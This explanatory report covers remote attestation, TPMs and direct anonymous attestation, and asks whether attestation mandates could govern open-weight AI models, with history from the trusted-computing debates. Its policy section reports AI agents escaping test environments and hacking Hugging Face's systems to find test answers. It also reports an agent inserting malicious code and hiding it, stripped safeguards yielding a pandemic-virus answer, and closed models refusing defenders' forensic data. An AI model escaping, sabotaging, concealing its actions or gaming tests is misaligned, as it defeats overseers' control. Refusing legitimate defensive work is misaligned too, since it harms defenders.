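# Remote attestation mandates and open-weight AI models

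## How remote attestation works and what open-weight models are

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what it is and what software it runs. The computer sends a report signed with a key held in its hardware, where neither the software nor, in many designs, the owner can access it. A company can use attestation to check its own servers, and a bank can use it to decide which systems it will deal with. An attestation mandate is a rule, or a condition of access that works like one, under which a device, file or model without an accepted proof is refused.

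Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, others can download, run and modify. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without connecting to the developer or, licence terms aside, asking permission. A mandate that covered these models would therefore raise the question of what people may run on their own machines. The answer depends largely on the mechanism, especially on who writes the list of acceptable software.

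### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function computes a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, from a file of any length. This string is called a hash, and the same file always gives the same one. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its hash standard that any change to the input will, with very high probability, give a different result. Nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given hash, or find two files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of software or data, which the machine records before running it.

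A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature from that key and a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the message came from the holder and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The signature does not hide the message.

A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a named owner. The signer usually has a certificate from somebody else, so certificates form a chain that ends at a key the checking party decided in advance to trust. In attestation, that key usually belongs to the hardware manufacturer. The key and the hardware together are the root of trust, on which every later proof depends.

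### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties to an attestation. Published in January 2023, it is an informational document from the body that writes internet standards, not a standard itself. The attester is the device that has to prove something. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device's signing hardware is sound. The verifier checks the proof against an allowlist of acceptable measurements and keys, and the relying party acts on the result, for instance by granting or refusing access. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

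*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a December 2024 guide by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, describes the full remote attestation procedure for routers, switches and firewalls. The devices it covers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component now common in laptops and servers. At the factory, the manufacturer provides the TPM with private keys that never leave it, and with certificates that carry the device's serial number.

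When the device starts, a first piece of code measures the second piece before handing over control. The second piece measures the third, and so on up to the operating system. Each measurement goes into a register inside the TPM. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing there. It can only "extend" the register, an operation that 3mdeb (2020), a firmware company, describes in a walkthrough of its boot code:

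new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function, and || joins the two values end to end. The device also logs the individual measurements in the order it made them.

Later the verifier sends the device a fresh random number, a nonce. The TPM puts the register values and the nonce into one data structure and signs it. This signed report is a quote. The device returns the quote and the log, and the verifier works through a series of checks:

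1. Does the certificate chain lead back to a manufacturer on the verifier's list, and is the signature on the quote valid?
2. Is the nonce the one the verifier just sent? If not, the device may be replaying a report from a time when it was in better order.
3. Do the measurements in the log, hashed together again from the start, reproduce the signed register value?
4. Are the measurements that matter on the allowlist?

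If any check fails, Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the device.

A toy hash, H, illustrates the arithmetic by joining two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. One machine's measurements are 31 for the firmware, 58 for the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) and 74 for the operating-system kernel. A second machine is identical except for a changed bootloader, whose measurement is 12.

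| Step | Approved machine | Machine with changed bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Register at reset | 00 | 00 |
| After firmware | 0031 → 31 | 0031 → 31 |
| After bootloader | 3158 → 54 | 3112 → 08 |
| After kernel | 5474 → 42 | 0874 → 01 |

The verifier accepts only 42. The second machine returns 01, with a genuine signature over the correct nonce, so the relying party refuses it access. Suppose an intruder on that machine edits the log to list 58 in place of 12. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and gets 42, which does not match the signed 01. The intruder could instead feed the register an extra measurement before the kernel loads, chosen to return it to 54, the approved machine's value at that point. Finding one takes seconds in this toy example. The measurement 30 turns 08 into 54 (830 divided by 97 leaves 54), and the kernel's 74 then brings the register to 42. With a real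 hash function, nobody can feasibly find such a measurement.

The verifier can tell from the number 01 only that the new bootloader is not on the list, not whether it contains malware, a security patch or the owner's own improvements. In *Remote Attestation*, an engineer's account of running the procedure across a fleet of servers, Wisehart (2026) points out that ordinary firmware upgrades break attestation for this reason until someone authorized to do so approves the new values.

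The proof covers only the software that the machine started with, so an attacker who breaks in later can leave the boot measurements unchanged. Nothing measures the first code that runs, so the verifier has to trust it. Fedorkow and colleagues add that a thief who moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device may make the counterfeit indistinguishable from the genuine device.

The verifier's result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties as needed. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the device's evidence and forwards it to a verifier it chooses. The device's owner may have no say in either model. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract or modify the attestation keys, because the owner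 could then forge the evidence.

Remote attestation can leave a device's owner in control. The owner can install their own keys alongside the manufacturer's, run their own verifier and write their own allowlist, and the guide for network equipment provides for all of this. Attestation becomes a problem for the owner when someone else's allowlist governs access to something the owner needs.

### Blocking software and reporting it

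People often confuse Secure Boot with attestation. The US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that Secure Boot uses two lists stored in the machine. A program runs only if it matches the allow list and does not match the deny list. The lists usually come from Microsoft and the machine's vendor, but an owner can replace them, and the NSA publishes instructions for doing so.

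Secure Boot controls what a machine loads but cannot by itself prove its state to an outsider. Attestation can provide such proof, but it doesn't stop any software from loading. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes the TPM, which records what the machine loaded, as "an observer by design". An owner who switches Secure Boot off can start any system they like, and the TPM will still produce valid quotes. A bank, employer or network that reads those quotes can then refuse the machine access.

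A measurement can also have a local effect, because a TPM can hold a secret and release it only while its registers contain particular values. Microsoft's disk encryption works this way by default, so a change to the boot software can leave the disk locked and the machine unable to read data it needs.

### Trusted execution environments

Boot attestation covers the whole machine, so the verifier has to assess every layer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's own operator and can attest to what it runs. With a TEE, the verifier needs to trust the processor and the program inside the protected part, but much less of the rest of the machine.

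Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) for sensitive work, mostly on rented servers. A hospital, for example, can withhold patient records until a cloud server proves which program will read them, and the cloud company's administrators cannot see the records while the program runs. How well this protection holds depends on the attacker. Birkholz and colleagues give a TEE as an example of moderate protection. For high protection, they cite specialised hardware that resists attackers who open the chip or disturb its power supply.

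They also list a use that concerns AI directly. A manufacturer wants to put a machine-learning model into devices it sells without letting anyone, including the customer, see the model's details. The device must attest to the manufacturer's server before the server releases the model, or the key that decrypts a copy already on the device. This works because the manufacturer can withhold the model or the key. The developer of an open-weight model has already published the file, so it can withhold neither. Any mandate for open models would need to make access to something else depend on attestation, such as the full use of a chip or a place on a hosting service.

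### The people around an open-weight model

The term "open-weight" refers only to a model's parameters. Many developers publish these but keep the training data and training code private. The public receives files containing billions of numbers, with enough description to load them into standard software.

Several kinds of people then handle those files. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) urges policymakers to keep track of this chain as they write rules for it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, lists model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers, and complains that attention usually goes to the providers alone. For attestation a slightly finer division helps:

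- The developer trains the model and publishes the weights.
- A modifier makes a changed copy, or derivative. The usual methods are fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (storing each number with fewer bits) and merging (combining the weights of several models).
- A repository stores the files and lets others download them.
- A hosting company runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it.
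- A local user runs it on a machine at home or at work.
- A researcher opens it up to study its internals, or retrains it to test how its safeguards hold.

A hosting company operates many similar servers and has customers who may want evidence of what they are paying for. A local user usually runs the model only for themselves, so nobody else is expecting an attestation from them unless a rule requires them to provide one.

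The largest repository is Hugging Face. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing which models descend from which, reports the site's own count for 23 November 2026 as 3,265,679 models, of which 441,895 are tagged for text generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used data on 1.86 million models, so the total has grown by about three quarters since that data was collected. The same study traced family trees in which one published model has many fine-tuned, quantized and merged descendants over several generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models two or more steps removed from the original.

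### Why every derivative has a new hash

Measurement can extend beyond the operating system. Birkholz and colleagues describe how the kernel can measure an application, just as the bootloader measured the kernel. A program that loads an AI model can also hash the weights file before using it. Some proposals for AI chips would use this hash to approve models.

A hash depends only on a file's bytes, so it can change completely even when the model's behavior barely changes. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 128 billion bits. Flipping the least significant bit of one parameter gives the file a completely different hash, but no user is likely to notice a difference in the answers. Quantization rewrites nearly the whole file, with the aim of making the model smaller while keeping its behavior close to the original. Converting the file to another format also changes the hash,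 even if every parameter stays the same.

Training away a model's refusals also changes its hash, and nothing in the new hash shows that this change is more serious than the harmless format conversion. An allowlist of hashes can therefore confirm that a model is an exact copy of an approved one, but it gives no information about any other model, including whether a change was trivial or dangerous.

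Comparing models' weights can work somewhat better than comparing hashes for tracing ancestry. *Spanner* belongs to a line of research that uses the weights to estimate how closely two models are related, which a hash cannot show. However, even a close relative of a safe model may be unsafe.

Adding the derivatives to the allowlist would require someone to decide which of them belong there. Computing three million hashes is easy, but experience with verifying ordinary software is not encouraging. NSA found in 2024 that few vendors published the measurements a verifier needs, even though these companies have paying customers and a manageable number of releases. The makers of derivatives include hobbyists who upload a file and do not maintain it. Derivatives are also labelled inconsistently. *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to identify quantized models on Hugging Face by searching names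 and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit", because no single marker existed.

A verifier can also list signing keys instead of hashes, and accept any model that an approved person has signed. An approved modifier could then sign their own derivatives without needing a new approval for each file, but someone would still have to decide which people to approve.

### From voluntary checks to legal duties

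Attestation raises very different concerns depending on who demands it. The mildest case is an operator checking its own machines. In Wisehart's example, a company refuses network certificates to any of its servers that booted into an unexpected state. The company owns the servers, writes the allowlist and deals with the consequences when the list is wrong. This attestation is voluntary and takes no choice away from anyone outside the company.

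Attestation becomes a market condition when a business requires it of others. A bank, for example, can refuse to transact with an unattested system without any statute telling it to. Customers can go elsewhere if only one bank in twenty does this, but if every bank does, or if one company controls the only route to a service, the requirement has much the same effect as a law, even though no legislature has debated it.

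A law can require attestation by making it an offence to operate without an accepted proof, or by barring sales without one. People then can't avoid the requirement by switching providers, at least within the country. But a statute is public, courts can review it, and it can give people whose device or model fails the check a right of appeal that a private company need not offer.

Other laws may permit attestation as one option among several. Such a law might require a company to show where its chips are or which model it serves, and accept a signed proof, an inspection or an audit as evidence. A company only has a choice if it can afford the other options, so a small host that cannot pay for an audit may have to use attestation.

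Rules that require only the hardware do not exclude anyone because of the software they run, but they make a later attestation requirement cheaper because the equipment is already in place. The US Defense Department has directed its components since 2014 to buy computers with a TPM, and operating-system vendors have set similar conditions. NSA tells department buyers that purchasing the devices is enough to comply, even if they never use the TPM. It recommends further uses, such as monitoring boot measurements, but has not yet made them compulsory across the department because, it says, some of them might leave devices unavailable for some missions.

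## Why hardware controls are proposed for open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch it, withdraw it, or close the account of a customer who misuses it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can take down its own download page, but it cannot patch or recall the copies or see what people do with them. Hardware controls appeal to some people because everyone who runs a copy still needs a chip.

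### The case for controlling released models

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. These refusals depend on the model's parameters, so a user who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals by training it further. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that removal takes only minutes in some cases. MacCarthy also describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make a virus that could start a pandemic, and the model answered. The demonstration doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked.

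Removing a model's safeguards also limits the value of safety tests before release, because the developer tests the original model and a malicious user can run a modified copy.

MacCarthy thinks closed models have the same problem. Fine-tuning can strip their safeguards too, and MacCarthy argues that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can do the same. But a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training examples, test the result and refuse to run it. Distillation leaves the closed model unchanged and produces a separate one, and the original developer has no more control over that new model than it would have over released weights.

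Monitoring matters even when nobody intends harm. MacCarthy cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which agents using closed models from the two leading US developers followed instructions in unintended ways. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also escaped its test environment, though it did not intrude on anyone else's systems.

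A developer has fewer remedies for a model's misbehavior after releasing the weights, though these incidents don't show that open models misbehave more than closed ones. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. If someone discovered a similar fault after that release, Meta could publish a corrected model, but it couldn't make anyone switch to it.

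How much danger this adds depends on how capable open models are. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, a July 2026 account of the policy dispute, reports scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model scored 51 through June. Kimi K3 scored 57 in late July, about three points behind the strongest closed model. Closed developers have released stronger models since, and as of December the best open-weight models are probably some months behind. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders may therefore have only months to prepare before an open model matches it.

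Researchers have long disputed how much risk open release adds. In a December 2023 policy brief summarized by ComplexDiscovery, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton proposed assessing marginal risk, which is the danger open models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as web search. They thought the evidence of added danger was limited relative to the alarm. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the evidence rather than immediately restricting open models.

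Both judgements predate models as capable as Kimi K3, so their conclusions need rechecking, but their method still applies. When an open model is nearly as capable as the closed ones, most of its marginal risk arises because users can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring, not because it is more capable.

### The case for open release

Open weights let a business run and adapt a capable model without depending on the company that made it. Bommasani and colleagues credited open models with limiting market concentration and speeding up innovation. In July 2026 nearly 200 startups, organized as the Little Tech Association, similarly told the US government that banning Chinese models would raise small companies' costs and entrench a handful of American providers.

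Researchers need the weights to study a model's internals and test its safeguards, which a closed service may not allow. Having the weights also lets them repeat each other's experiments on a version that doesn't change. Companies that signed an industry letter in July said that closed systems can fail in ways outside reviewers cannot see.

Running a model on one's own machines also keeps data private. A law firm, for example, can analyze confidential documents without sending them to an AI company. But the firm must then handle the patching, monitoring and incident response that a hosting company would otherwise do, as ComplexDiscovery points out.

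Countries without large data centers have another reason to want open models. A university or ministry that could never afford to train a leading model can download one and adapt it to local needs, and a foreign supplier cannot later switch it off. But the largest models still need substantial hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Holding the weights alone would take 20 Nvidia H100s, a common data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The files already use only about 4.5 bits per parameter, which leaves limited room for further compression.

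Defenders can use open models as well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped during a test of their hacking ability, for which it had made them less likely to refuse requests. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, then hacked into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the intrusion, ComplexDiscovery reports. The leading American closed models had refused to process the forensic data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker.

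Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. Closed developers could reduce the problem by giving vetted security teams less restricted versions, but those teams would still have to arrange access before an attack and send their evidence to another company. A team running an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to do either, but attackers can download the same model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that open weights widen access and competition but rejects the claim that they reliably favor defenders. One successful defense is not enough evidence to settle that disagreement.

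*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a position between full release and none. Developers would share more capable models under suitable conditions, and withhold or restrict them where there is a credible threat of misuse. They would have to decide before release, while they still have a choice, and predict what other people will do to the model afterwards.

### The American dispute of 2026

In 2025, before Kimi K3 appeared, the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). SiliconANGLE writes that this would have effectively banned American companies from using these companies' models without a licence. ComplexDiscovery more accurately says that a listing mainly restricts exports to the listed company, while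 sanctions could restrict Americans' transactions with it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 21 July one of its executives, Huang Zhenxin, denied that the company had distilled a rival's model and credited K3's gains to its architecture. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable in a covert, industrial-scale operation. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft could face sanctions and Entity List designations.

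Public evidence did not settle the accusation. CNN reported that several AI researchers doubted there was enough time between Fable 5's public release and K3's completion for distillation on the alleged scale. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments unfounded.

On 23 July, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill on distillation. It would let AI companies and security researchers share information about distillation attacks and coordinate their defenses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

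The following day, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, published an open letter asking Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI and Google soon joined, and by 28 July the letter had 77 signatories, but Anthropic and Amazon had still not signed. Many signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Meta and Mistral publish them.

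Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei proposed tighter export controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Nvidia and Anthropic therefore both opposed a blanket ban but disagreed about the risks of release. Moonshot published K3's full weights on Hugging Face the same day, so copies would already have been in circulation before any later ban.

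The federal government's formal measures were milder than its threats. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, created a voluntary program in which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing. Little about the program was public, but in August MacCarthy wrote that it apparently excluded open-weight models, including American ones, and attributed this partly to the industry campaign. He agreed with the campaigners that a ban would be a bad idea, but argued that a developer's business decision to publish weights should not excuse it from review.

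### Existing law and the bills in Congress

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for general-purpose models. Providers that release these models under free and open-source licences are exempt from two of the four core duties, which cover technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

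Three major proposals are before Congress, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main approach | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
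| MONITOR Act | Announced by Sen. Adam Schiff on 3 December | Approval required before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government safety standards and liability for developers | Government evaluators inside companies |

The US House of Representatives' original *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a report, including the results of its risk assessments, by the time of release. The Act's cybersecurity duty covers only weights that are not public.

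The heavier duties in the July text depend on a company's size. Annual outside audits, for example, apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a published model would be far below those thresholds.

The Commerce Secretary could also have issued emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's models, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A developer could obey such an order by shutting down its service and download page, but this would not affect copies other people had already saved.

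The July bill's transparency and reporting duties consist of published frameworks, audits, reports and registration, none of which requires a signed proof from hardware. Hashim and colleagues mention no attestation requirement in any of the three current bills, and no special rule for open weights. The closest provision they describe, in the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require developers to limit the "inputs" to frontier development. Those inputs could include computing power, but the duty would fall on the developer, not on the chip or its later users. MONITOR's approval requirement would likewise apply before release.

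### Why some authors turn to the chip

MacCarthy argues that a compulsory safety review needs a ban on models that fail it, and that a ban could work because most people get models through repositories and run them on rented servers. US law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view that weights spread worldwide within minutes, and that an American ban would therefore stop only legitimate users.

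MacCarthy has the better argument about the largest models. Few people own 20 data-center chips, so most would have to rent them from a company that can check what it hosts. A model that fits on a laptop needs no hosting company, and people can share it without a repository. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach data centers and customers abroad, and proposes cooperation with China to close that gap.

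Hardware controls are another possible answer. Model files are easy to copy, but advanced chips require specialized factories, and only a few companies design and produce them. Every copy of a model must also run on a processor, even if someone has renamed, modified or privately shared it. Controls on chips could therefore still restrict a model's use after the developer, the repository and the hosting company have lost control of it.

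Proposals differ in what they would control. Amodei's export controls would limit who can obtain advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act concerns where exported chips are. Neither would make a chip check which model it is running. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses that further step. It would extend attestation to machines whose owners have no connection to the model's developer. A hospital running an unmodified model and a researcher studying an altered one would be affected as well as a criminal, because they all need the same chips.

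## Trusted computing and copy protection on personal computers

The computer industry first proposed attestation for privately owned machines around 2000. PC owners could install any operating system and write or change any program, as they still can. PC attestation is therefore the closest precedent for hardware checks on open-weight models, which people also alter and run on their own computers.

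### The industry alliance and Palladium

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard (HP), IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced an industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), on 11 October 1999. Companies that managed networks of PCs had no standard hardware for protecting keys or confirming that a machine had started properly, and the group set out to specify it. The group also promised in its founding announcement that a computer's owner could "maintain complete control over information contained by the system" (Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, 1999).

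The alliance's chip was the TPM, and IBM was selling laptops with one by May 2002. In *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance*, an overview from HP, Pato (2002) describes a typical use, in which an employer admits a laptop to its network only if the laptop has the required firewall and antivirus software. In April 2003, a successor body, the Trusted Computing Group, said it would adopt the specifications and invited the alliance's 200 members to join, as Fisher (2003) reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms*.

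Microsoft announced a more ambitious project, Palladium, in June 2002 and later renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). It would have divided a PC into two sides, one running Windows and ordinary programs and the other running protected programs under a small second kernel. In an interview published by Microsoft (2003), two of the developers listed its features as isolated memory, protected keyboard and screen connections, sealed storage and attestation. They compared attestation to a notary, who confirms who signed a document without judging its contents.

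As with today's trusted execution environments, a bank could have limited its check to the small kernel and the banking program, whatever else the customer had installed.

*A Trusted Open Platform*, a 2003 article by the system's designers, explains that the machine would identify each program by a hash of its code. A program could seal a secret so that only code with a chosen hash on the same machine could read it. The machine would still run any software, but a modified program could not open the original's secrets or pass for the original when a server requested an attestation.

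Ordinary updates would have had the same effect, so the designers needed a way to pass secrets from the old kernel to the new one. An administrator could type in the new kernel's hash, or the old kernel could contain a public key and accept any successor signed with the matching private key. The holder of the private key would then decide which versions inherited the data. For programs whose behavior depends on their input, the designers proposed hashing the program and the input together. The same method would suit a program that runs an AI model from a weights file.

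### The objections

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote the best-known criticism. *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) argues that the technology would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it. In one example, a PC proves to Disney's server that it is running an approved player, shielded from tools that could copy the film. The server sends the film encrypted, and the hardware releases the key only to that player. Disney could then set any condition, such as charging a dollar per viewing or banning certain hardware.

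Anderson thought the larger effect would be on competition. By a rule of thumb from economics, a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. In 2003 a law firm could leave Microsoft Office by installing another program, training its staff and converting its files. If a thousand clients had sent the firm protected documents, it would also need permission from each of them. The firm could turn off the protection but would then lose the keys to the documents.

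Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected more because of freedom than price. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he describes an employee who receives an illegal order in an email that a reporter's computer would be blocked from opening. He also warned that programs people already depended on could download new restrictions. He accepted encryption that leaves recipients free to do what they like with a message once they have decrypted it, and his own GNU project distributes a program of this kind.

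Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepted more of the technology. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003) corrects the common belief that the new PCs would refuse to run existing or unapproved software, and calls sealed storage an ingenious solution to a real problem. Its main objection is to attestation. Some banks at the time required Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another could set it to identify itself as Microsoft's. This would no longer work if the bank received a signed report of the customer's software. Schoen feared that attestation would also block Samba, a free file server that can replace a Windows server because Windows machines cannot distinguish between the two.

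The industry answered that attestation was voluntary. Schoen replied that people would face enormous pressure to attest if the services they needed required it. Intel drafted a policy on owner choice for its own version of the technology. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) judged the policy good practice but said it could not prevent abuse.

### Owner override

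Schoen's remedy was the "owner override", an early form of which appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). An owner physically present at the machine could make it sign a report describing any software the owner chose. A remote intruder could not do this, so attestation would still reveal a virus. An employer would hold the override for the computers it owned and could still enforce rules on its staff.

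Schoen acknowledged that, with the override, game companies could not use attestation to stop cheating, scientific projects could not trust results computed on volunteers' PCs, and film companies could not enforce their terms. In each case, the party relying on attestation distrusts the computer's owner, as a government would if it used attestation to check which AI model a chip was running.

The override also protects much less against deception than against malicious software, a weakness that Schoen's paper does not discuss. It requires someone to be at the keyboard, but a fraudster who can talk a customer into making a bank transfer can probably talk the same customer into using the override.

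According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, members of the Trusted Computing Group resisted the idea of an owner override. The TPM standard never included one. A contribution published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2003) weighed the override against a law that would let machines report accurately but prohibit companies from misusing the reports. It did not choose between them. A regulator would have trouble enforcing such a law, because a company can easily present an anti-competitive demand as a security measure.

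### The replies

David Safford of IBM Research answered the critics in October 2002 with *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), which points out that the TPM only responds to requests and cannot start or block a program. The specification contained no list of approved hardware, no list of revoked serial numbers and no certification of software, though Anderson had described all three. It also did not require the chip to withstand an owner with laboratory tools, which Safford took as evidence that the designers had not built it for copy protection. IBM had never recorded the keys that would let a stranger confirm that a report came from a genuine IBM chip, because no customer had asked.

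In his revised text of August 2003, Anderson describes the chip as passive but says the design has changed. He also assigns the approved list and the serial numbers to Microsoft's kernel instead of the chip. Safford was right about the chips on sale, and he explicitly left Microsoft to defend Palladium. His reply is a weaker objection to Schoen's argument. Schoen had already assumed that the hardware would run anything, and his concern was what other people would do with its reports.

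Microsoft's position was less consistent. *MS white paper says Palladium open, clean, not DRM* (Lettice, 2002) reported on a leaked draft in which the company distinguished Palladium from digital rights management (DRM), the industry's term for copy protection. But according to *Palladium summary?*, a mailing-list post from the same month, some people on the project thought that anyone who created digital information should be able to enforce any policy on its use.

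### What direct anonymous attestation hides

The industry had a better answer to concerns about privacy. Each TPM contains a unique endorsement key. If the TPM signed every report with this key, companies could compare records and track a machine from site to site.

The first solution was a trusted intermediary that checked the endorsement key and certified a fresh key for the TPM to use elsewhere. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, notes that this intermediary had to take part in every transaction and could identify the machine if it shared its records with a verifier. In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, which removes the need to trust the intermediary.

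The TPM first chooses a secret number, f. An issuer confirms that the TPM is genuine and signs f without seeing it. Later the TPM proves to a verifier that it holds a signed secret, but reveals neither the secret nor the signature. It also gives the verifier a pseudonym, N:

N = ζ^f

The base ζ is a number that the TPM's host computer picks at random or derives from the verifier's name. For example, suppose f is 7 and every result is the remainder after division by 23. If a bank's name gives the base 4 and a video service's name gives 3, the TPM's pseudonym is 4⁷ = 8 at the bank and 3⁷ = 2 at the video service. With numbers of realistic size, the two companies cannot feasibly tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same chip.

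The TPM must also prove to the bank that it holds f, the exponent 7 in 4⁷ = 8. It picks a random number, say 5, and sends 4⁵ = 12. The bank replies with a random challenge, 3. The TPM calculates 5 − (3 × 7) = −16. Powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it can add 22, a multiple of 11, and send 6. The bank computes 4⁶ × 8³ = 2 × 6 = 12, which matches the number the TPM first sent. The bank can't work out f from the 6 because it never learns the random 5. In the real protocol, the challenge comes from a hash, and the proof also covers the issuer's signature.

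If a thief extracts a TPM's secret and publishes it, verifiers can still recognize fake chips that use it, because they can compute the pseudonym that the secret produces. For example, if the secret is 7 and a bank uses the base 4 and the modulus 23, the bank computes 4⁷ mod 23 = 8 and refuses any chip that presents the pseudonym 8.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
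| Issuer | That a particular genuine TPM obtained a credential | Where the TPM uses the credential |
| Verifier, with a new random base each time | That a genuine TPM signed the report, and what software the report lists | Which TPM it was, and whether it has visited before |
| Verifier, with a base it keeps | The same, and whether this TPM has visited before | Which TPM it was, and what it does elsewhere |
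| Malicious software on the owner's machine | The machine's identity, which it can add to any message | Nothing relevant |

The issuer and verifier cannot identify the machine even by pooling their records. But the verifier still learns what software the machine runs, so it can refuse everyone who uses a modified kernel without knowing who they are.

*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, by Smyth, Ryan and Chen, identifies and repairs a flaw in the original scheme that an eavesdropper could exploit. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reports that millions of chips contain the scheme, but identifies faults in the version for TPM 2.0. One fault could reduce the strength of a key from 128 bits to 85 and let an attacker who took over a computer recognize that computer's earlier anonymous reports.

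### Attempts to require copy protection by law

While the industry debated voluntary hardware, Senator Fritz Hollings proposed compulsory copy protection. The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002) would have banned shipping a "digital media device" across state lines unless it met a security standard, and banned removing the protection afterwards. According to *S. 2048*, USENIX's summary of the bill, manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had 12 months to agree on the standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have chosen one. The summary concludes that the bill would probably have made open-source media players and general-purpose computers illegal.

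The bill failed, but it is the closest parallel in this history to a possible AI chip mandate, because it would have applied to every device regardless of how its owner used it.

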